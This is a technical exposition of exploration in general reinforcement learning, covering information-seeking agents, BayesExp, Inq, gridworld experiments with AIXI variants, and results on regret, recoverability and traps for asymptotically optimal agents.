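Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent that maximises expected information gain. If the agent sees h' after history h, its information gain is

IG(h' | h) = Σ w(ν | hh') · ln( w(ν | hh') / w(ν | h) ),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new and old beliefs about which environment it is in.

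Tossing a coin the agent knows is fair leaves every weight unchanged, so each logarithm is ln 1 and the gain is 0. The first pull of the lever changes the weights of the two kinds from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0, so the gain is 1 · ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The second pull changes nothing, so its gain is 0. An agent that maximises information gain therefore pulls the lever once and has no reason to toss the coin.

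Expected surprise is the sum of the expected information gain and the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. In the example with a rich and a poor environment, the mixture gives the first gamble a 35% chance of winning, so the expected surprise is 0.647 nats. An agent that knew the environment would still expect a surprise of 0.500 nats, because the gamble wins 80% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The remaining 0.147 nats are the expected information gain. Deterministic environments have no noise, so maximizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected information gain.

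Leike defines information gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If the first gamble wins, the weight of the rich environment rises from 25% to 57%. The agent becomes less certain, so the entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.56 to 0.68 nats, and the gain is negative by Leike's definition. The divergence, which can never be negative, is 0.23 nats.

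Seeking surprise can fail even without noisy observations if the mixture includes environments that may stop producing observations, as AIXI's mixture does. Leike gives an example with two equally likely environments. Action α produces an observation with probability 0.1, and this observation reveals the true environment. Action β produces an observation with probability 0.5, but it is always the same observation in both environments. If either action produces no observation, the interaction ends. The surprise-seeking agent values α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5 bits, so it chooses β, even though the expected information gain is 0.1 bits for α and 0 for β.

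Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It avoids traps because they offer nothing more to learn, so an unrewarding place with something left to learn would still attract it.

### A finite supply of information

There is a limit to how much information any policy can expect to gain. Each step's expected gain equals the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and entropy cannot fall below 0. Over an infinite lifetime, the total expected gain is therefore at most the entropy of the prior,

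Ent(w) = Σ w(ν) · ln(1/w(ν)).

The prior's entropy, Ent(w), is 0.69 nats for two equally likely environments and 6.93 nats for 1,024. It is also the prior-weighted average of the earlier bound ln(1/w(μ)) on the total prediction error. These expectations are under the mixture. If μ is the true environment, the expected total information gain can be larger, but it is at most Ent(w)/w(μ), because the mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times its probability under μ and information gain is never negative.

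This limit lets an information-seeking agent learn about policies that it does not follow. Write V_IG(π) for the expected information gain of policy π over a given number of steps, and V_IG* for the highest such value. Write KL_μ(π) for the divergence between the true predictions and the mixture's predictions about what π would produce over those steps. Expected information gain is the average of such divergences over all environments, weighted by the posterior, so

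w(μ | h_t) · KL_μ(π) ≤ V_IG(π) ≤ V_IG*.

The information-seeking agent always follows the policy with the highest expected information gain, V_IG*. If V_IG* stayed large, the agent would eventually exceed the limit on how much information it can gain, so V_IG* must go to 0. Since the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to 0, the prediction error must go to 0 for every policy π. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

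A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. In the example with a door that hides either treasure or a pit, it settled on weights of 0.2 for treasure and 0.8 for the pit, and never opened the door. Opening it would have given 0.50 nats of information, so an information-seeking agent would open it.

The guarantee covers only what could still happen from the current history. An agent that opened the door at step 10 may never learn what it would have found behind it at step 11, but this no longer matters for its decisions.

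### BayesExp

An agent that also wants reward must sometimes stop seeking information. A simple plan is to seek information until some step and then follow the Bayes-optimal policy forever. The result of Orseau and colleagues implies that the agent would lose almost nothing if it switched late enough. But Leike points out that the agent cannot check whether it is late enough to switch without knowing the true environment.

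BayesExp uses a quantity that depends only on the agent's own beliefs. Lattimore, in his thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013), introduced it as a combination of AIXI and the information-seeking agent. In Leike's version, the agent has a threshold ε_t that falls towards 0, and it repeats two steps:

1. It calculates the highest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next H_t(ε_t) steps.
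2. If this gain is above ε_t, it follows the most informative policy for all of those steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action.

In the treasure example, BayesExp opens the door once the threshold is below 0.50 nats, even though it assigns the pit a probability of 80%.

The argument for weak optimality has two parts. The first is that the agent does well when it isn't exploring. By the inequality above, a low V_IG* means the agent's predictions about every policy are nearly right. If the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.5 and V_IG* is 0.0001, the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats for every policy, and no event's probability is off by more than 0.01. The agent's estimate of any policy's value within its horizon is therefore off by at most about 0.01, so the policy it considers best is within about 0.02 of the true optimum.

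Second, exploration becomes rare. Each exploration phase has an expected information gain above the threshold ε_t, so by step t there can be at most Ent(w)/ε_t phases on average over the prior. With 1,024 equally likely environments, γ = 0.9 and ε_t = t^(−1/3), the threshold falls to 0.01 by step one million. This allows an average of at most 693 phases of at most 44 steps each, or about 3% of the steps so far. By step one billion, the share is below 0.05%. In any single environment, the bound on this share can be up to 1,024 times as large, but it still goes to 0. A phase also lowers the agent's value shortly before it begins, which roughly doubles the number of bad steps.

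In this calculation, the time spent exploring is at most of the order of H_t(ε_t)/ε_t. The condition on the horizon comes from requiring this bound to grow more slowly than t. Leike notes that if H_t(ε)/t goes to 0 for every ε, a threshold ε_t that falls slowly enough will meet this requirement. He credits the proof of the full theorem to Lattimore.

If the horizon grows in proportion to time, a single late phase can spoil the average, as it can with Thompson sampling. Since BayesExp is deterministic, Lattimore's impossibility result for such horizons applies to it.

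In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) also combined a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one. They proved bounds on the algorithm's sample complexity and showed that it adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

### Inq

BayesExp is deterministic, and no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), by Cohen and colleagues, uses the same measure of information as BayesExp but explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues had in mind environments that keep entering new states, such as a conversation with a chatbot.

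An expedition of length m is a plan for the next m steps, including how to respond to what happens on the way. For every m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it takes the action prescribed by that expedition with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V_IG },

where V_IG is the expedition's expected gain at its start and η is a constant. Inq also considers expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago, and gives each of them a chance to continue. The rest of the time, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

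The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. For each length m there are m possible starting times, so expeditions of that length have a total probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)). These limits (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1.

The second term makes exploration depend on what there is to learn. In the earlier example, a door can be opened only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and an agent with an exploration rate of 1/ln t could easily never open it. If Inq gives even odds to a reward behind the door and η = 1, opening the door at any of these steps would give it 0.69 nats of information, so it does so with a probability of at least 1/2. The probability that it misses the first four opportunities is at most 1/16.

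Inq also becomes more curious about an action the longer it neglects it. In the two-armed example from the discussion of Thompson sampling, the second arm may start giving rewards at any step k. After a failed pull at step 1,000, pulling the arm again at the next step is expected to yield only about 0.000015 nats of information. If Inq leaves the arm alone until step 2,000, the arm has had 1,000 more chances to start giving rewards, and a pull is expected to yield about 0.004 nats. Inq then tries the arm with a probability of about 0.4% per step from one-step expeditions alone.

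### Why Inq is strongly optimal

Cohen and colleagues first show that exploration fades. Inq gives each step of an expedition the same probability ρ, so it completes an m-step expedition with a probability of at least ρ^m. The expected gain from completing it is at least ρ/η. At each step, Inq therefore expects to gain at least ρ^(m+1)/η over the next m steps. Since the supply of information is finite, the expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps is at most

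m · η · Ent(w)/w(μ).

Because the sum is finite, ρ goes to 0 with probability 1 for each length m. With ten equally likely environments and η = 1, the limit for m = 1 is 23, so the probability of a one-step expedition can exceed 0.1 on at most about 2,300 steps on average. For m = 3, the limit is 69, but the sum is over fourth powers, so the probability of a three-step expedition can exceed 0.01 on as many as 6.9 billion steps.

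The total probability of exploring goes to 0, even though there are infinitely many expedition lengths and the probability of each could fade more slowly than the last. Expeditions longer than 100 steps have a total probability of at most 1/101, and the probability of each length up to 100 goes to 0. The same argument works for any cut-off m, with a bound of 1/(m+1), so the total eventually stays below any positive number.

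The first result implies that Inq's beliefs become accurate for every course of action. Suppose its predictions about some m-step policy were wrong by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. Because the true environment keeps a positive posterior weight, the most informative m-step expedition would offer at least a fixed amount of information infinitely often. The expedition's probability ρ could not go to 0, which contradicts the first result. Inq can therefore stop exploring an option only as it runs out of things to learn about that option.

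Finally, if m is large enough, the steps beyond the next m carry almost none of the discount weight. Inq's predictions for the next m steps are eventually accurate for every policy, so its Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. Inq also follows that policy almost all the time. For example, with γ = 0.9, a horizon of 29 steps and a 0.1% chance of exploring at each step, it has a 97% chance of not exploring during the horizon. The gap between Inq's value and the optimal value therefore goes to 0 with probability 1.

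The argument needs a single m that works at all times, so it applies only to bounded horizons.

### What it costs not to commit

BayesExp and the Thompson agent carry out a long test in one go, while Inq decides at every step whether to continue. Cohen and colleagues concede that Inq's approach may seem inefficient, but if the agent always became locked into long expeditions, its value would fall sharply infinitely often. Suppose exploiting pays 0.5 per step, exploring pays nothing, and γ = 0.99. An agent that has just committed to an expedition of 230 steps has a value of about 0.05. Each such commitment puts its value 0.45 below that of exploiting, however rare these commitments are. Inq's value stays close to 0.5 when it begins an expedition, because it will most probably abandon the expedition at the next step.

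The vault example shows what Inq gives up in return. Suppose the vault environment has a posterior weight of 0.1, so that a full test is worth 0.33 nats, and there is nothing else to learn. With γ = 0.9, the vault opens after three consecutive "down" actions. Inq begins the test with a probability of at least 1/36. After the first "down", it can complete the test through either the original expedition or a new two-step one, so it takes the second "down" with a probability of at least 1/9. The third "down" is Bayes-optimal, since it sacrifices only one step's reward. Inq therefore completes a test from any given step with a probability of at least 1/324, which is quite practical.

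With γ = 0.99, the vault needs 29 "down" actions, and finishing becomes Bayes-optimal only when nine or fewer remain, so Inq has to make the first 20 moves by exploring. When r moves remain, only expeditions of at least r steps can yield information, and their total probability is at most 1/r. The probability that Inq makes all 20 moves in a row is therefore below one in 10^25. BayesExp performs the whole test as soon as its threshold falls below 0.33 nats, and a Thompson agent does so on one draw in ten. Inq would be by far the slowest of the three to open this vault, although it has the strongest guarantee in the limit.

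### What these agents need

The counting arguments for both agents require a prior with finite entropy. The standard universal weights 2^−K(ν) have infinite entropy, because there are so many complicated environments that their small contributions add up to infinity. Cohen and colleagues therefore use weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for some ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits starts with a weight of about 2^−110 instead of 2^−100. They say their results hold for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, but their proof that exploration fades uses the finite entropy.

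A dogmatic prior can delay such an agent's exploration for a very long time, but cannot prevent it permanently. With ε = 0.1 in Leike and Hutter's construction, the expected information gain from testing whether departing from the fixed policy ends all reward is about 0.30 nats. BayesExp departs once its threshold falls below that value. With the much stronger dogma that keeps AIXI on the poor arm from its first step, where ε = 2^−23, the expected gain is only about 0.000002 nats. A threshold of t^(−1/3) takes about 10^17 steps to fall that low.

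These agents also give up reward for information that has no bearing on it. In the example with gold, silver and plain environments, lever C gives a reward of at most 0.3 and is never the best choice. With equal weights on the three environments, pulling it yields an expected 0.64 nats of information, so BayesExp and Inq have a reason to pull it, while an optimistic agent does not. A screen that shows a random but fixed pattern of 1,000 bits, one per step, offers 693 nats in total, a thousand times as much information as a lever that could double the agent's reward.

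*Exploration Potential* (2016) criticises explicit exploration strategies for ignoring the reward structure in this way. It proposes a measure based on how uncertain the agent is about the value of policies that might be optimal. Uncertainty about lever C would not count, because no optimal policy in any of the three environments pulls it. The measure directs exploration toward information that could change the agent's decisions, as optimism and Thompson sampling do implicitly.

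Neither agent is computable for the class of all computable environments, because the expected gain is a sum over infinitely many environments and the agent has to search for the policy that maximises it. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq is computable for many smaller classes, such as finite ones, and they found that an approximate version did about as well as BayesExp in simulated gridworlds. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* defends the complexity of these methods by arguing that few others are known to work in general environments. In particular, there is no obvious way to extend upper confidence bounds, a standard form of optimism for bandits, beyond finite-state Markov environments.

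AIQI, the 2026 agent by Kim and Lee, avoids calculating information gain, but it keeps exploring at the same rate even when there is nothing left to learn.

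## How the agents compare in simulated gridworlds

None of these agents can run in the class of all computable environments, so experimenters test scaled-down versions in small mazes. Aslanides and colleagues published the first experiments with AIXI's variants, using software Aslanides had built for his thesis, *AIXIjs*. These tests show how an agent explores over a few hundred steps and how an imperfect planner distorts its behaviour. They cannot confirm or refute guarantees about behaviour in the limit or across all computable environments.

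### The mazes

The standard maze is a 10 × 10 grid of empty tiles and walls, with one tile that dispenses reward. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It gets −1 on an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 with probability 0.75 on the dispenser. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent has to step on it, and perhaps wait there, to identify it. The agent starts in the top left corner with a uniform prior and γ = 0.99. Each result is an average over 50 runs, which in the thesis usually last 200 steps.

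A Bayesian mixture over all possible mazes would be far too large. Even a 6 × 6 grid with only walls and empty tiles has 2^36 possible layouts, about 70 billion. The experiments therefore use two smaller models.

- In the location model, the agent knows the maze and knows that it contains exactly one dispenser, but not where. There are at most 100 candidate environments, and the first reward of 100 settles the question.
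- In the tile model, the agent learns the layout as it goes and estimates each tile separately. After n visits to a tile without a reward, it gives the next visit a 1/(n + 2) chance of one. Finding one dispenser tells it nothing about the other tiles.

The location model suits a Bayes-optimal agent. The penalty is 1 per step whether the agent waits or walks, so it loses nothing by searching until it finds the dispenser. The model contains nothing like the long unrewarded detours that Orseau used to prove that AIXI stops exploring.

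### Planning from a sample of futures

The agents can't calculate the best policy exactly even in these mazes, so they use ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The planner simulates m steps into the future, records the rewards in a tree of possible histories, and repeats this κ times. In each simulation, after history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V̂(ha)/(m(β − α)) + C · √(ln T(h)/T(ha)).

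V̂(ha) is the average simulated return of action a, and α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards. T(h) counts the simulations that have reached h, and T(ha) counts those that then took action a. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the planner has rarely tried. With C = 1 and 100 simulations through h, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07 and one tried 60 times gets 0.28.

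Most of the experiments use κ = 600 and m = 6. There are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions, so the planner tries only a small fraction of them. The first six steps also carry only 6% of the discount weight for γ = 0.99, whereas the effective horizon for ε = 0.05 is 299 steps. In the software, Thompson sampling and BayesExp also commit to a policy for only m steps, although their optimality proofs depend on committing for an effective horizon.

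One demonstration in *AIXIjs* shows the effect of the short horizon. A special tile raises every later reward to about 10^16, but the agent keeps looking for the ordinary dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it.

Planning errors lower the scores even when there is nothing to learn. An agent that knew the dispenser's location still earned less reward than the optimal policy. Its planner doesn't detect that a step left followed by a step right leads back to the same tile, so it wastes simulations on going back and forth. The agent's reward approached the optimum as the number of simulations, κ, increased. With very few simulations, it never reached the dispenser. Aslanides considers about 400 a realistic minimum.

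The planner has its own exploration problem. In a chain environment, an agent can take a reward of 4 immediately or forgo it for six steps to get 1,000. Aslanides gave the agent full knowledge of this environment and varied C. With C between 0.05 and 0.5, the agent reliably collected the 1,000. With C = 0.01, the planner chose the immediate reward, and with C = 1 or more, it found the larger reward only some of the time.

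### Seeking knowledge in a maze

The thesis measures how much of the maze each knowledge-seeking agent visits. One agent maximises information gain. The other two seek surprise, with one valuing an observation of probability p at ln(1/p) and the other at −p. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps.

| What the agent maximises | Location model | Tile model |
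|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Surprise, valued at −p | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Surprise, valued at ln(1/p) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The choice of model affects exploration as much as the choice of agent. In the location model, an agent has nothing left to learn after its first large reward. The information-seeking agent then wanders at random, because no action has any value for it. The surprise-seekers stay on the dispenser, because its irregular rewards are the only thing they still can't predict. How much of the maze an agent visits therefore depends on how soon it happens to find the dispenser, which explains the large standard deviations. In the tile model, there is always more to learn elsewhere, and the information-seeking agent visits over 90% of the maze within 100 steps.

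The two surprise-seekers probably differ in the tile model because of the planner. It must divide returns by the range of possible rewards, but the surprise reward, ln(1/p), has no upper limit. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000, which makes ordinary surprises negligible next to the planner's bonus for rarely tried actions.

When he put a tile that shows random symbols next to the starting position, both surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent ignored it, as the theory predicts.

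### The Bayes-optimal agent

In the location model, both surprise-seekers also earned clearly more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. This was partly a coincidence, because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward. Aslanides still found the result perplexing, because he expected the Bayes-optimal agent's reward to be an upper bound for any Bayesian agent with the same prior. But that bound applies to the average over the prior, and all 50 runs used the same maze with the dispenser in the same place, so another agent could do better there without contradicting the theory. This doesn't explain why the gap was so large. More than tripling the number of simulations didn't remove it, and Aslanides left open whether the software had a bug.

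The two reports disagree about which model is better for the Bayes-optimal agent. Aslanides and colleagues write that the agent performs significantly better with the tile model, because having more to learn keeps it from getting stuck. The thesis reports that it earns considerably less reward with the tile model, which has less prior knowledge built in and sometimes leads the agent to leave the dispenser and look for another. Both reports say the agent explores more of the maze with the tile model. With either model, it practically stops exploring after about 150 steps.

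An agent can lose reward by ceasing to explore when there are several dispensers. In one example on a 20 × 20 grid, the Bayes-optimal agent explored much of the maze but settled on a mediocre dispenser without discovering a better one. A dispenser that pays out 75% of the time yields about 75 per step, so each step spent searching elsewhere reduces expected reward by about 76. In the standard maze, the agent gives up no payouts by searching until it finds the only dispenser.

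Aslanides also demonstrated a dogmatic prior. The agent starts in a corner, and its prior assigns high probability to the neighbouring tiles being traps, where it would lose 5 reward per step forever. It loses only 1 per step by waiting, so it stays in the corner for the whole run, although the maze has no traps. Its short planning horizon doesn't make it move, because the expected losses would start immediately.

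### Why Thompson sampling does worse

The Thompson sampling agent earned much less reward than the Bayes-optimal agent in the standard maze, even though Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and the Bayes-optimal agent is not. In all 50 runs, the Thompson agent failed to find the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

Thompson sampling does worse than the Bayes-optimal agent partly because of how it searches. Each environment in the location model has a dispenser on one tile, and the optimal policy is to go there and wait. If the Thompson sampling agent draws a new environment every six steps, it makes about 33 draws in 200 steps, for up to 100 candidate tiles. It often waits longer than it needs to, since four steps on a tile without a reward make it over 99% certain that the dispenser isn't there. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving through unvisited tiles, because its posterior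 shifts toward them as it rules others out.

The second reason is that the planner simulates only six steps ahead. If the agent draws an environment whose dispenser is farther away than that, none of its simulated futures contains a reward, and it does nothing useful. Without walls, only 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the starting corner. A longer horizon would bring more tiles within reach but would also make the agent wait longer on each wrong tile.

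The prior favours the Bayes-optimal agent here too. The true maze is one of at most 100 equally likely candidates, so Thompson sampling has no misleading prior to overcome. Its extra exploration would help in an environment where the Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too soon, but the location model doesn't contain one.

Thompson sampling needs less computation than the Bayes-optimal agent because it plans in one environment instead of a mixture of up to 100. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the performance gap narrowed, but the Bayes-optimal agent stayed ahead.

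The Thompson agent beat a Q-learning agent, which used a standard model-free method and took a random action 5% of the time. The Q-learning agent's average reward was still negative after 200 steps. This poor result can't be attributed to random exploration alone, because the agent also treated all tiles with the same pattern of neighbouring walls as the same place.

### Testing the simplest maze first

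The minimum description length (MDL) agent needs its environments ordered by simplicity. All the mazes in the location model have programs of about the same length, so Aslanides ordered them by the dispenser's position, row by row from the top left.

With the usual noisy dispenser, the agent fails completely. Its first hypothesis is that the dispenser is on the starting tile, so it waits there. After 200 steps without a reward, that hypothesis is about 10^120 times less likely than at the start, but its probability is still above zero, so the agent stays for the whole run. Aslanides notes that in a longer run the computer would eventually round the probability down to zero, and the agent would abandon the hypothesis. Aslanides and colleagues also give a version of the agent that weighs simplicity against how well an environment fits the data, but their experiment effectively uses strict falsification.

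The MDL agent beat the Bayes-optimal agent when the dispenser always paid out, partly because of the order of the MDL agent's list and probably also because of planning errors. The Bayes-optimal agent did worse with the reliable dispenser than with the noisy one, although a reliable dispenser is easier to recognise. Aslanides and colleagues attribute this to the agent planning only six steps ahead, which becomes difficult once it has quickly ruled out most of the candidate tiles.

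### Inq and BayesExp on a larger grid

Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no results for it. Cohen and colleagues later ran it in the same software alongside Thompson sampling and their own agent, Inq. They used 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids with one dispenser and kept the earlier settings of 50 runs, γ = 0.99, 600 simulations and a horizon of six steps.

On the small grid, the three agents had similar average rewards over time. On the large one, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson agent moves at random whenever it draws a dispenser that is out of reach, while the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles. The grid sizes support this explanation. Without walls, the first dispenser drawn has a 28% chance of being within six steps of the corner on the small grid, but only a 7%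 chance on the large one.

The comparison includes only asymptotically optimal agents, so it doesn't show whether Inq gains anything over a Bayes-optimal agent. Thompson sampling kept up with Inq on the small grid but fell well behind the Bayes-optimal agent in the 2017 experiments, so Inq may well trail the Bayes-optimal agent there too. These mazes also can't separate Inq from BayesExp, although Inq has the stronger guarantee, because good exploration in a gridworld just means visiting new places, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and both agents do that. The horizon also limits Inq to expeditions of at most six steps.

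Cohen and colleagues say little about how sensitive Inq is to its exploration constant η, except that values up to 1 worked well. They used η = 1. With 100 equally likely dispenser locations, stepping onto a new tile has an expected information gain of 0.039 nats. Under Inq's formula, the probability of a one-step expedition is therefore about 4% for η = 1 and would be 39% for η = 10. Expeditions of three or more steps already reach the formula's upper limit at η = 1 if they visit only new tiles, so a larger η would mainly add short detours.

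### AIQI against an approximation of AIXI

AIQI earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI in three small tasks, given the same computing time. For these 2026 experiments, Kim and Lee replaced the uncomputable mixtures with context tree weighting, a fast Bayesian method that predicts each bit of a sequence from a limited number of preceding bits. The AIXI approximation used this method to model the environment and planned with Monte Carlo tree search, while AIQI used it to predict returns directly.

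Kim and Lee ran AIQI and the AIXI approximation eight times on each task. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random, the poker game used three cards, and the gridworld had 4 × 4 tiles. To keep the running time manageable, they stopped the AIXI approximation after 10,000 steps, versus 100,000 for AIQI, and on the grid they cut its planner to 40 simulations per action with a horizon of 12 steps.

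At the listed decay rate, AIQI's exploration rate takes about 46,000 steps to fall to its minimum of 1%. In rock-paper-scissors, the AIXI approximation would still be choosing 95% of its actions at random at the end of its 5,000-step learning period. Both agents therefore learned mainly from random play at first.

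## What exploration costs where mistakes cannot be undone

In the simulated mazes, a wrong step usually lost the agent a little reward, and it could walk back. Outside such mazes, many mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. If an environment may contain such traps, no agent can guarantee low regret, and an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal has to keep testing actions that may destroy it.

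### Two doors

Regret is the undiscounted reward that a policy π loses in the first m steps compared with the best informed policy:

R_m(π, μ) = max_π' E_μ^π'[r_1 + … + r_m] − E_μ^π[r_1 + … + r_m].

A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in it, meaning that R_m/m goes to 0. Bandits with k arms are learnable, since the best algorithms have a worst-case regret on the order of √(km). For two arms and a million steps, this is about 1,400, ignoring constants, or 0.14% of the steps.

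Hutter's heaven and hell example is not learnable. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the doors are swapped. Over m steps, a policy that chooses the left door with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)m in the first environment and pm in the second. The two regrets add up to m for every p, so at least one is m/2 or more. The agent cannot find out which door is which before it chooses, and afterwards it can no longer use what it has learned.

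A safe option does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, where a door hides either treasure or a pit, the agent can earn 0.6 per step by waiting. But the earlier calculation of its shortfall also applies to regret, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.24m in one of the two environments.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. Researchers usually prove regret bounds either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. With episodes, the environment may reset after each one, or the bound may measure each episode's loss from wherever earlier episodes left the agent. If the bound is measured that way, falling into a trap counts as a loss only in the episode in which it happens. Kosoy observes that an algorithm with sublinear regret by this measure, on a sufficiently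 general class of environments, eventually enters every trap it encounters.

Asymptotic optimality also ignores losses from past mistakes, so in the two-door example even a policy that is certain to choose hell, and has a regret of m, is asymptotically optimal. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues consider such standards unsuitable for high-stakes uses. Cohen and colleagues concede that an agent that kills itself on the first step is asymptotically optimal but "not very useful". They defend the standard as a more modest demand that a learner make the best of whatever situation it is in.

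### Recoverable environments

Regret can be sublinear if mistakes eventually stop mattering. Leike, Lattimore and their coauthors made this precise in their paper on Thompson sampling. An environment μ is recoverable if

max_π | E_μ^π*[V_μ*(h_t)] − E_μ^π[V_μ*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the optimal policy for μ. Both terms measure how much an agent can still earn if it acts optimally from step t onwards. In the first term it has also acted optimally before step t, and in the second it has followed some other policy π, however bad.

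In the two-door example the difference stays at 1. Now suppose that an agent can earn 1 per step in one place, or stray into a side area from which it needs five steps without reward to get back. While returning, it loses the discount weight of those five steps. Under the weights e^(−√t)/√t, that is 22% of the remaining weight at step 100, 2.5% at step 10,000 and 0.25% at step one million. This share shrinks toward zero, so the environment is recoverable. It is enough that the optimal policy finds the way back, whereas in an ergodic process the agent would have to return no matter what it did.

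Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount function meets three conditions. The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the horizon must grow more slowly than time. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so under these discount conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

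The proof compares the agent with the policy that collects the most reward up to step m. Because the environment is recoverable, the two could do almost equally well from any late step onwards. Because the agent is optimal in mean, it does achieve almost that much on average. After some step t_0, the other policy's expected discounted future reward therefore exceeds the agent's by less than ε. A lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted reward:

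R_m ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

For example, let ε = 0.05, t_0 = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, with the weights e^(−√t)/√t. The horizon is then about 6,000 steps, and the bound is about 66,000, or 6.6% of the steps. As m grows, the first and last terms become negligible, and the bound falls towards 5% of the steps. The same argument works for every smaller ε, so R_m/m goes to 0. The theorem gives no rate, because nobody knows t_0 in advance.

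Each condition on the discount function rules out one way the agent could lose reward. If some steps had zero weight, the agent could waste all of them. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent could repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of its horizon, each time losing a fixed fraction of all the reward so far.

Geometric discounting meets the three conditions but makes recoverability very demanding. With γ = 0.9, the five-step return uses up 41% of the remaining weight at both step 100 and step one million, so the environment with the side area is not recoverable. Since the horizon never grows, the environment would have to make recovery faster and faster. Bandits are still recoverable, because one pull does not affect the rewards available from the next.

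Under geometric discounting, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret when there are no traps. Suppose the agent's room gives a reward of 0.3 per step, and another room, twelve unrewarded steps away, gives 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the normalized value of going there is 0.9^12 ≈ 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 from staying, so the optimal discounted policy never leaves. Its regret over m steps is 0.7m − 12. If rewards are instead discounted with the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the optimal policy leaves within a few dozen steps.

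Another approach keeps the traps and lowers the benchmark. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) defines a worst-case optimal value, in effect the average reward that an agent can still reach after the worst possible start. For any countable class of environments in which temporary losses stay short, a single policy reaches this average in all of them. The benchmark distinguishes traps from temporary setbacks, but it can be so low that every policy meets it, as in the two-door example, where it is 0.

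### Agents that try everything

Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. He credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter develop this idea into two theorems in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

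They call an event accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring forever,
- a computable plan of action,
- a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0,

such that following the plan for k steps from that situation would always cause the event with a probability above ε. For example, a robot might pass an unguarded staircase every day, and driving along the edge for five steps might have a 0.1% chance of ending in a fatal fall. If there is no such combination, the event has become inaccessible.

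The theorems also require the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some bound less than 1. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow every computable plan from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, infinitely often and for any given number of steps.

To see why, suppose the robot drives along the edge 99 times and then never again. There is a computable environment, "paradise", that behaves exactly like the true one until the robot completes its hundredth drive and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The robot never completes that drive, so its history is the same in both environments, and its value stays below 1 by some margin. But whenever it is one step short of completing the drive, taking that step would be worth 1 in paradise. If the robot is in that position infinitely often, the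 gap between the optimal value and its own value does not go to 0 in paradise, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

For a plan of one step, the robot is in this position every time it passes the staircase. The proof then lengthens the plan one step at a time. If the robot completes the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, then by the same argument it completes all five infinitely often.

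The first theorem states that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For example, if the robot's destruction is accessible infinitely often, the robot makes infinitely many attempts, and the probability that it survives n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With a risk of 0.1% per attempt, the probability of destruction is 63% after 1,000 attempts, 99.3% after 5,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

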